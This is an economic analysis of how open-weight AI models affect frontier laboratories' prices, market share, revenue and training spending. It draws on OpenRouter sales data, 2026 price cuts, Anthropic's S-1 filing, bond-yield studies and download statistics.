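OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's monthly AI tokens, according to *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026). Microsoft's Azure service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter did in all of 2025. Because OpenRouter's data leave out most AI usage, they could make open models' share look higher or lower than it is.

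| What the data miss or distort | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT | Open share looks too high, because the biggest subscription services run closed models. |
| Companies' direct contracts with closed laboratories | Open share looks too high. |
| Companies' direct contracts with hosts of open models | Open share looks too low. |
| Models running on users' own machines | Open share of use looks too low. |
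| Buyers who join OpenRouter because they like trying different models | Switching looks easier and more common than it is elsewhere. |
| Agents that resend long texts | Whichever models agents prefer look more popular than they would in a count of finished tasks. |

Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's 2025 data overstated the open share on balance, because OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare suppliers and makes it easy to switch. That is plausible for purchased use, especially if subscriptions are counted. It is less certain for total use, because nobody knows how much local use there is.

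The large number of programmers on OpenRouter could bias the data in either direction. Programming needs stronger models than translation does, which favours closed models, but programmers can also switch suppliers more easily than most people.

Local use affects laboratories' income only when it replaces something the user would have paid for. Laboratories lose no sales when a hobbyist runs a local model instead of using a free chatbot, but they lose revenue when a company moves a paid workload to its own servers. Such a move would barely change closed models' share of revenue, because the company stops paying for the closed model without buying tokens from anyone else. Suppose closed models earn $96 million and hosted open ones earn $4 million. If local models then replace a tenth of the closed sales, the closed share of revenue falls only from 96% to 95.6%.

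## Do open models lower what frontier firms can charge and earn?

Open models can reduce a closed laboratory's income even if it keeps all its customers, because it may have to cut prices to keep them. Prices for closed models fell in the second half of 2026, by 90% or more for OpenAI's cheapest model and by 20% for the most expensive models. Open models probably explain part of the fall in price for cheaper models, but OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have cut prices on their most expensive models mainly in response to each other.

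### Prices from June to November

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. OpenAI was then selling GPT-5.6 in three sizes: the flagship Sol at $5 and $30, the mid-range Terra at $2.50 and $15, and the small Luna at $1 and $6. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026).

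More price changes followed within weeks. In August, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for its mid-priced Sonnet 5, and Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, according to *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's finance channel, 央视财经. OpenAI then reduced Sol to $4 and $20 for three months. Franzen reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) that both new models cost at most half as much as their predecessors.

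The most expensive models kept their list prices for longer. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable from June until 9 November, when it launched Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40 (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Eight days later, OpenAI also cut its prices from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 with GPT-6.2 Astra (Willison 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*).

| Product line | Price in June or July (input / output) | Latest price (input / output) | Change |
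|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 (September) | −90% / −92% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 (November) | −60% / −67% |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 (September) | −20% / −20% |
| Anthropic Fable | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 (November) | −20% / −20% |

Laboratories could still charge a good deal for being ahead. OpenAI's best model cost more in November than in June. Sol was its flagship in June, but in September OpenAI placed Astra above Sol in its lineup, at twice Sol's original input price.

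For coding agents, costs fell faster than list prices because labs also cut the price of rereading cached text. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's list price in September, but its price for reread text fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimated that this cut made agents 70% to 75% cheaper to run. The estimate assumes that rereading is 96% to 99% of the bill. If it is instead 96% to 99% of the tokens, the saving is closer to half, because rereading a token costs much less than writing one.

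### Why prices fell

OpenAI credited its July price cuts to efficiency. It reported that one set of improvements reduced the cost of serving its model by 20% and that another made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If both apply in full, the cost per token falls by about 30%. That could cover Terra's 20% price cut, but it could cover Luna's 80% cut only if serving Luna had previously cost less than 29 cents of each dollar of revenue. OpenAI also mentioned other gains, such as models taking a more direct path through their work, which reduce the number of tokens per job but not the cost of each token.

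The timing is also hard to explain by efficiency alone. Price cuts often come months after a launch, but these came after three weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Although the efficiency work covered the GPT-5.6 family, the price cuts ranged from nothing for Sol to 80% for Luna. The models differed more obviously in the competition they faced.

Luna's competitors included cheap open models. DeepSeek had released V4 Flash in April at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, and Luna's original prices were 7 and 21 times as high. Woolf points to a chart OpenAI published with the cut, comparing models by quality and cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at its old price. But the new price also put Luna in competition with a closed model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds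 to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*.

By September, OpenAI had cut prices further than it needed to compete with K3. GPT-6 Sol's list price was a third below Moonshot's launch price for K3, and K3 reportedly needs more tokens for the same task. DeepSeek had raised its price for V4 Flash nearly fourfold at the end of August, according to data from Zhang and colleagues. Buyers did not have to pay the increase, because other companies could still host the weights for less. But the developers of open models were not pushing prices down everywhere, and something else must have contributed to the September cuts.

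Competition between the closed laboratories is the most likely explanation for the price cuts. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September. A week later, OpenAI halved Sol's price for reread text to 5% of the input price, the same ratio as Anthropic's. The November price cuts to Fable and Astra matched to the dollar.

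Open models may have played some part even in November. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th. On the index Raschka used, it matched the best score any closed model had on 1 September, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic cut Fable's price five days after Moonshot's release. Five days is very little time to plan a price change in response to a rival's model, though Anthropic may have expected the release.

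Lower costs and competition also work together to reduce prices. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to serve than Opus 5, which made a lower price affordable. A laboratory without close rivals could have kept more of the saving as profit. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a September conference said open models and cheaper releases from OpenAI and Anthropic were helping business customers control costs.

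### Setting the price without winning the sale

Patience argues that open models could set prices without winning market share, and a small example shows how. Suppose an open model can do a job for 30 cents, and a customer would pay 20 cents extra for a closed model's quality and support. The laboratory can charge up to 50 cents, so it keeps the customer at 49. If the open model's price then falls to 10 cents, the laboratory has to drop to 29. It loses 41% of its revenue from that customer, even though the open model's market share stays at zero.

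Open models could therefore be putting strong pressure on closed ones even though closed models earned 96% of revenue on OpenRouter in 2025. But if the argument is right, closed models' prices should fall when open models improve or become cheaper, and the clearest early test found little sign of that. Zhang and colleagues examined prices on OpenRouter for eight weeks from 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Sellers changed prices less than a third as often as at other times. They made 17 cuts across 246 paid models, eight of them to DeepSeek's and Meta's own models. The models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek V3 fell in price by 9% on average, while the least expensive rose by 5%.

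Developers may not have to lower their prices much even when other companies offer the same model for less. For 43 open-weight models, Zhang and colleagues compared the developer's own price with that of the cheapest outside host. The median developer price was about 3.7 times the host's. Some of that gap may exist because the cheapest hosts are slower or less reliable, and list prices don't show how many customers paid them. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which charged roughly 10% to 25% more than the cheapest host.

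List prices can also hide the effect Patience describes, because large customers may negotiate private discounts. Laboratories may also respond when they price their next model, leaving the old one's price unchanged.

That second response is common. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a given level of capability and speed fell by 71% a year from 2024 to 2026. But the prices of the same models, tracked from week to week, fell by only 14% a year, and rose by 11% when weighted by usage. Most of the fall came from new models that offered more for the same money. Of the 2026 changes above, OpenAI's July and August cuts applied to models already on sale, but the cuts from September onwards came with new models.

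### How fast a model loses its place

Zhang and colleagues mainly ask how quickly a trained model loses its earning power. A model's weights don't wear out, so any decline comes from changes in what else customers can buy. They reconstructed weekly sales of every model version on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived web pages, and added each version's price and test scores. They count each fixed set of weights as its own version, so Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are separate.

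A version counted as frontier if its capability at launch was in the top tenth of those on sale. Its share of revenue was measured from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt it. From that point, the median frontier version lost half its share within twelve weeks, three quarters within twenty, and about 96% within a year.

GPT-4o, for example, reached 18% of paid revenue on the platform but had fallen below 1% a year after its launch. How fast a model loses share depends on the work. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in about seven months, while their share of translation didn't fall during the first year. Programmers respond most strongly to a more capable model, so they leave an old one soonest.

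To find out who gained the lost share, Zhang and colleagues used older versions with unchanged prices as a reference group. They assume that such a version's own appeal stays the same, so they attribute any fall in its share to better alternatives. For 28 frontier versions still on sale a year later, they divided the loss as follows.

| Who or what took the share | Part of the average loss |
|---|---|
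| Newer versions from other developers | 84% |
| Newer versions from the same developer | 14% |
| Free tiers, small models and others outside the main data | 6% |
| Price changes to older versions | About 0% |

Smaller items, some of them negative, bring the total to 100%. The split between developers is uncertain. If customers prefer to stay with the same developer when they upgrade, that developer's newer versions account for about a third of the loss, though rivals still account for the largest part. The figure for rivals also depends on the reference group, and it drops to 53% when that group includes only versions at least a year old.

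The finding about prices doesn't mean that customers ignore them, because a new model that wins customers by being cheaper is counted as a newer version, not as a price change. Most of the data also predate the price cuts of summer 2026.

The table also doesn't isolate open models, which can appear both among newer rivals and in the group outside the main data. Zhang and colleagues' figures therefore support Dean Ball's claim that a frontier model has only a few months to earn enough to justify its cost, but they don't show that open models are the reason. Other closed models would quickly displace a closed model even without competition from open ones.

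### A smaller share of a larger market

A model version can lose almost all its market share and still earn about as much as before if the market grows enough. Suppose it starts with 10% of a market worth $10 million a month and a year later has 0.8% of one worth $125 million a month. Its share has fallen by 92%, but it still earns $1 million a month.

This is close to what happened on OpenRouter. Paid revenue there grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than near its start, or 39% less under a broader definition of the frontier. But the platform also grew faster than the leading laboratories. If a version's market had grown only as fast as the laboratories' total revenue, the version's income would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

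A developer's position lasts longer than that of any single model version it releases. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even as its newer models replaced older ones. When a release extended a developer's capability lead over the others, the added lead shrank by roughly 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than individual versions lost share. Training a model gives the developer a product to sell, and also methods, data and skills for building the next one.

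A single version still has to earn quickly to repay its own training. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% gross margin and a market growing about as fast as the laboratories themselves, its annualized revenue one month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. For a model that cost $500 million, that is $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year. A laboratory can accept less if the work also improves its later models.

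OpenRouter data probably overstate how fast laboratories lose customers overall, because OpenRouter's buyers switch more easily than large companies do. Laboratories' own chatbots may also differ, because the laboratory usually moves users to the new model itself.

### What if open models came closer?

Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model narrowed from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of capability. In Zhang and colleagues' model, if open models gained that much again, the market share of the free alternative (the "outside option") would rise from 19% to 39%.

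The rise follows from how strongly buyers respond to capability. By the study's estimate, a gain of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's appeal by e^2.74, or about 15, so a gain of 0.36 standard deviations multiplies it by about 2.7. The outside option starts with 19% of the market and the other models with 81%. Multiplying 19 by 2.7 gives about 51, which is 39% of the new total of 132.

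The same response determines how fast closed developers would lose share if they all stopped improving while open models continued. If θ is buyers' sensitivity to capability, s₀ the outside option's share and g the frontier's yearly growth, the rate is

θ × s₀ × g = 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03 ≈ 0.53 log points a year.

A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original share, which gives the earlier figure of 41% a year. With the closer open models, the loss is 1.09 log points, or 66%, a year. Even without them, a developer that stopped while all its rivals continued, including closed ones, would lose 2.07 log points, or 87%.

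These rates apply to laboratories that stop improving their models. If they keep up with the frontier, the exercise implies a one-time loss of about a quarter of their sales, as their combined share falls from 81% to 61%. At OpenRouter's recent growth rate, market growth would offset that loss in about six weeks. It would take longer in a slower market, and the laboratories would still earn less than they would have without the loss.

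The exercise keeps prices fixed, but the study also has a formula for the price a laboratory would choose. If p is the price, c the cost of serving, S the laboratory's market share and λ buyers' sensitivity to price, then

(p − c)/p = 1/(λ(1 − S)).

A laboratory with a smaller share charges a smaller markup. With three equal laboratories and λ at 1.87, the value that fits a 73% gross margin, prices fall by about 14% if all three reset them after open models catch up. Each laboratory's gross profit falls by about a third. In this formula, open models lower prices only by taking customers. It can't represent the threat Patience describes, which lowers prices even if nobody switches, so the true effect on prices could be larger.

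The outside option is also a poor stand-in for open models. It includes closed models' free tiers and leaves out well-known open models such as DeepSeek's, which count among the main competitors. Its measured share fell from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards, even though open models drew closer to the frontier over the whole period. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived the increase to 39% from the demand formula rather than observing it.

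Zhang and colleagues had no price experiment either. Laboratories choose their own prices, and an expensive model may have advantages that tests miss, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. They tried to use DeepSeek's arrival in January 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same calculation gave similar results for eight-week periods with no such event. Their estimates of λ range from 0.69 to about 2, depending on the method.

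That uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a price cut costs a laboratory money. Zhang and colleagues estimate λ at 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49, from the few occasions when closed developers changed the price of an existing model. If λ is 0.87 for a cut as large as Luna's 80%, and rivals don't respond, use eventually grows about fourfold and revenue falls by a fifth. Revenue falls by almost two thirds at the bottom of the range and more than doubles at the top.

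### Do laboratories invest too little or too much?

When a laboratory improves its model, it takes some of its new income from other laboratories. Economists call this business stealing. It encourages too much investment, because the laboratory counts all of its new profit as a gain, but society gains nothing from the part that other laboratories lose. But users also benefit by more than the extra amount they pay. The laboratory doesn't receive that benefit, which encourages it to invest too little.

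Zhang and colleagues compare the two effects. If laboratories set prices by the formula above, the ratio of business stealing to uncaptured benefit is

(1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s),

where s is the laboratory's own share. With s₀ at 19% and s at 27%, the ratio is 0.74. For every $100 of benefit that users receive without paying for it, rivals lose $74 of profit. Society therefore gains $26 that the laboratory ignores, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that laboratories invest too little. A planner who counted everyone's gains would value a small improvement 17% more than the laboratory does.

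Closer open models lower the ratio to 0.51. More of the customers that an improved closed model attracts would then come from the outside option, which the study assumes earns no profit, so the improvement would take less profit from rivals. By the same formulas, the planner's valuation is about a third above the laboratory's, roughly twice the earlier difference. Zhang and colleagues estimate that buyers would gain from the better open models themselves by an amount equal to 18% to 49% of yearly spending on paid models. Open models could therefore benefit users today while making laboratories less likely to invest as much as would benefit users later.

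The conclusion about underinvestment holds for every estimate of λ in the study, with gross margins between 40% and 80%. It assumes that rivals don't change their plans in response, although the study's game of release dates also supports it. However, the planner counts only profits, users' benefits and the cost of computing. In Gan's model, where each laboratory's speed adds to a shared danger, laboratories move too fast. Both conclusions could be true, because a better model can be worth more to its users than its developer earns from it and still impose a risk on everyone else.

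## Has spending on frontier training fallen?

Spending on frontier training has almost certainly not fallen. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that OpenAI's computing bill is tripling every year. Open models improved greatly over the same period. Spending may have been even higher without them, but the evidence on that is much weaker.

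These bills cover both training and serving customers. Epoch AI separates research computing from the rest where company figures allow it, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that the public should be able to track this split. But if a bill quadruples in a year, spending on training falls only if training's share drops by more than three quarters, for example from 60% to below 15%.

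### Customers, investors and parent companies

A laboratory can pay for training with its customers' money, with money from investors and lenders, or with the profits of a parent company's other businesses. Its training budget is

T = R − C + I + P,

where R is revenue, C is every cost other than training, I is outside funding (including savings from earlier rounds) and P is money from a parent. A fall in revenue cuts the budget by the same amount only if nothing else changes.

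Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before first selling shares to the public. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Financing brought in $110.8 billion, about 28 times as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, adds that the company held $131.7 billion at the end of June, out of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised.

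If competition had cut Anthropic's revenue in those six months by a fifth and its costs had stayed the same, it would have taken in about $3.3 billion less. That is most of its operating cash flow but only 2.5% of its cash. A price war of that size would not have forced it to train less in 2026.

In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). That is roughly $107 billion a year until then, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to grow considerably, or its investors to cover the difference. Most customers pay by use, many without a long-term contract, so they can leave while Anthropic still has to meet its commitments.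 Open models could hurt Anthropic more by slowing its revenue growth than by lowering its current margins.

OpenAI depends on investors even more. Patience notes that its annualised revenue turned out in October to be about $50 billion, not the widely reported $70 billion. Epoch AI puts its computing commitments for 2026 alone at about the same amount. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). In July, 凤凰网 relayed an internal forecast that the company would use up about $218 billion of cash from 2026 to 2029 and stop losing money in 2030 at the earliest. Its investors are therefore betting on profits in the 2030s. If open models convinced them that those profits would never come, OpenAI could run short of money while its sales were still rising.

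A low margin isn't necessarily a sign of competition, either. OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) attributes the drop to the cost of serving users who don't pay. Only about 59 million of OpenAI's 900 million weekly users paid.

Google and Meta can pay for training with money from their other businesses. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model at the frontier, and three days later gave away the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either model. A company like this can keep training as long as its main business is profitable and its managers think the effort is worthwhile, so lost model sales affect training least at such companies.

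### When Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 and by only 45% in the third. Figures from Parekh, Rubio-Licht and Josh You show no such slowdown in its computing bill, which suggests that its training budget does not closely follow its sales.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
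| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | $944 million | $2.51 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Nearly $10 billion | Just under $0.60 |

Anthropic's computing bill rose by about 75% in the quarter when revenue growth slowed. One quarter is weak evidence, though, because a laboratory orders computing capacity long before it pays for it. Anthropic probably committed to much of this spending when growth was fastest. If open models led it to start cutting budgets in the summer of 2026, the cut might not appear in its bills until 2027 or later.

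The slowdown came in the same quarter as Kimi K3 and the first big price cuts, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mostly to causes other than open models. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with its data-retention rules, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Some people also think demand dips in the summer. On this account, Anthropic lost ground mainly to other closed laboratories.

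Investors became less enthusiastic. Bankers had suggested that Anthropic was worth $2 trillion, but by late October some investors thought $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion more likely. To raise $60 billion, the company would have to sell 3% of itself at the higher value and 4% at $1.5 trillion. The extra dilution would hurt existing shareholders, but it would hardly stop a training run.

The losses in the filings are weak evidence of whether Anthropic can afford to train. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as investors valued the company more highly, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Rubio-Licht attributes the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing, but computing cost less than $10 billion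 and revenue was $17 billion, so most of that loss must have had another cause.

Anthropic also has a strong reason to protect its training budget when money is tight. More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*), so if it trained less, it would soon have much less to sell. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI develop better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A laboratory in this position would probably cut almost anything else before training. Falling profits might then have no visible effect on training for years, until investors stop paying and training drops suddenly.

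### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 was the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, because it was sudden enough to allow a before-and-after comparison. Press reports cited by Björkegren blamed R1 for the record fall in Nvidia's market value a week later. Investors may have sold because R1 suggested that good models needed fewer chips than people had thought, or because it threatened the profits that pay for chips. Only the second reason bears on the argument that freely available models slow frontier development, and we can't tell from the fall in the share price how much each contributed.

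The large cloud firms kept increasing their capital spending. On 4 February 2025, Alphabet told investors that it expected to invest about $75 billion that year, up from about $52 billion in 2024. Two days later, Amazon indicated about $100 billion. By the end of October, Alphabet had raised its forecast to $91–93 billion and Amazon to about $125 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the cloud firms' capital spending on AI for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, a record that still wouldn't buy enough computing to meet demand.

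Axios attributes the increase to the Jevons paradox, in which people spend more on something because it has become cheaper to use. If the cost of an answer halves and people ask for three times as many, total spending rises by half. Jensen Huang has said that markets misjudged the effect of DeepSeek and then of Kimi, but as Nvidia's chief executive he has a financial interest in demand for chips.

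R1 clearly didn't cause a collapse in AI investment, but these figures are much weaker evidence about frontier training. Data centres also serve customers and run older models, and Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier laboratories. Cloud firms can rent out machines to run free models, so R1 could have given them reason to build more even if they expected laboratories to train less. Every firm also learned of R1 at the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare against.

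The cloud firms are also nearing the limit of what they can spend without borrowing or using savings. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated in *The finances of AI* that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once they borrow, lenders' expectations begin to matter for them as well.

### How large an effect could growth hide?

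Nobody can observe what laboratories would have spent without open models. Their revenue has grown so fast that even a large effect from open models could be invisible in the totals. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

Suppose a laboratory would have raised its spending from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, but open models cut that larger budget in half, to $20 billion. An outsider would see spending double and might conclude that open models had not reduced it.

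The same arithmetic shows how much delay a smaller budget causes. If spending grows by a factor g each year and open models permanently remove a fraction f of it, the laboratory reaches any given level of spending late by

12 × ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g) months.

| Share of the budget lost | Delay if spending quadruples each year | Delay if spending triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 months | 1.2 months |
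| 25% | 2.5 months | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 7.6 months |

If open models cut a laboratory's budget by a quarter, its spending would be set back by only about three months at recent growth rates. The delay would be longer if growth slowed for other reasons, since the laboratory would need more time to make up the loss.

The delay also keeps getting longer if open models reduce the growth rate of spending. Spending that grows fourfold a year rises sixteenfold in two years. At threefold a year, the same increase takes two and a half years. After a second sixteenfold increase, the slower laboratory is a year behind. Better methods could shorten the delay in capability.

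Comparing laboratories might reveal some of the missing effect. If open models cut training budgets by cutting profits, laboratories that depend on model sales should have expanded more slowly than those inside Google and Meta. But Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, so even a substantial difference in growth would be hard to detect.

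There is a little direct evidence about investors. Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's building plans, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. In *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, PitchBook accepts that open models narrow the gap in test scores, but argues that they don't replace the close integration with customers' software that keeps large accounts. If most investors think this way, open models have probably taken little from training budgets so far. However, the note's comparison with Opus 4.8 suggests that it was written before Kimi K3.

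### What bond markets did

Björkegren looked at long-term bond yields for signs of what investors expect from open and closed models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price. In theory, yields should rise if people come to expect either enormous wealth or human extinction, because both make saving for later less worthwhile. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead found that yields fell around major AI releases, but nearly all the models in it were closed.

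Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed, and tracked long-term US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Yields fell by about 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the two movements cancelled out.

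Many of these windows overlap, so Björkegren also used a regression to separate releases that came close together.

| 30-year US government bonds | Ordinary bonds | Inflation-protected bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed releases | Down 13 to 18 basis points | Down 7 to 10 |
| Open releases | Up 11 to 15 | Up 7 to 9 |
| Difference | 27 to 30 | 15 to 18 |

The smaller movements in inflation-protected bonds suggest that part of the effect was a change in expected inflation. One-year yields barely moved.

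The difference between open and closed releases is the most robust result. It held when Björkegren dropped individual releases and when the sample included only 2023 and 2024, although it was not statistically significant in some smaller samples. Björkegren also randomly divided the same release dates 5,000 times, and few of these divisions produced a gap as large. The rise around open releases is less certain and in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Neither the models' quality, their distance from the frontier, nor whether the open ones were Chinese consistently explained the pattern.

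Open releases might raise yields because they let many more companies build and adapt AI systems, and those companies borrow to do it. Total investment in AI would then rise, but mostly for using models, so frontier training could still receive less money. Investors might instead expect open models to bring faster growth or greater danger, or they might care about who receives the gains. The two kinds of release might also have coincided with different economic news by chance.

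The movements are large enough to warrant caution. If each of the 23 open releases had raised yields by 10 basis points, the combined rise would have been 2.3 percentage points, when the average long-term yield was only about 4.25%. It is hard to believe that language models affected the US government's borrowing costs that much in under three years.

Share prices would be a more direct test of the claim about profits, but Björkegren's results for them are too noisy to settle it. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones, and so did the S&P 500. With the 2025 releases included, the difference for the S&P 500 shrank to about zero, and Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Many of these results weren't statistically significant. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose profits open models threaten most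 directly, had no publicly traded shares during the period.

### Shortages, interest rates and a deliberate delay

If frontier training slows down, profits lost to open models will be only one possible cause. A shortage of chips could also slow it, however much money laboratories have, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November 2026. If a laboratory can afford $60 billion of computing but can find only $40 billion worth, open models could reduce its income by $10 billion without changing how much it trains. The loss would begin to affect training once chips became easier to get, so a shortage can hide the effect of open models as well as be mistaken for it.

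Electricity is another limit. Patience describes a planned data centre in Essex where Microsoft was due to rent about 23,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. The local network operator reportedly warned that a grid connection might not come until the 2030s, and Microsoft pulled out.

Borrowing has also become more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI models. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power and relies heavily on debt, fell 15.5% on 14 October after bad inflation data, and yields on some of its bonds rose above 15%. Two data-centre companies cancelled or postponed share offerings around the same time. Lenders were still willing to finance projects with a reliable customer, so this wasn't a general loss of faith in AI. But a cut in computing budgets in 2027 could easily result from higher interest rates, even if it followed the release of another strong open model.

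Laboratories can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the S-1 as ruling out this kind of restraint unless the whole industry joined in.

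Anthropic's legal structure makes such a choice easier. As a public benefit corporation, it has to weigh its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to its S-1, its founders would control 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share offering. Outside investors could refuse to provide more money, but they couldn't force faster training by voting for it.

Someone looking only at release dates might later blame cheap competition for a gap in Anthropic's models. The gap may also matter less than it seems. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

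## How do open releases spread capabilities, and to whom?

Open models have had no visible effect on total training budgets, but they have clearly spread. By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). A release can reach people who use the model, developers who adapt it, and rival laboratories and governments that learn from it. Cheap closed models could have given some of these people much the same capabilities.

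### People who use the models

Other companies can host an open model, so access to it depends much less on its developer's prices, computing capacity or choice of countries to serve. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Closed models were ahead only in South America and Western Europe. But open models were used in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, so some of this adoption is probably experimentation.

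Some users of open models had no commercial service available to them. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

Researchers often measure spread by downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, whose total downloads rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion a year later. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of the later total, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. These figures show where the developers are based, not where the users are. Less data is available on users, but Hugging Face (2026) reports that models are typically most popular in the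 region that produced them.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a nightly automated test can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a cloud company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one. Totals also depend on which models they include. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Lambert and Brand counted 154 million in February 2026, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. They left out models that don't generate text, which may explain part of the difference.

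Most downloads are of models far below the frontier. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The strongest open models spread mainly through hosting services, so token counts such as OpenRouter's are a better measure of their reach than download counts.

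### Developers who adapt them

A developer who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from a particular job. This costs far less than training a model from scratch. Developers can also compress the model to fit a smaller machine, or merge it with another. Closed laboratories let customers adapt their models only in the ways the laboratories allow.

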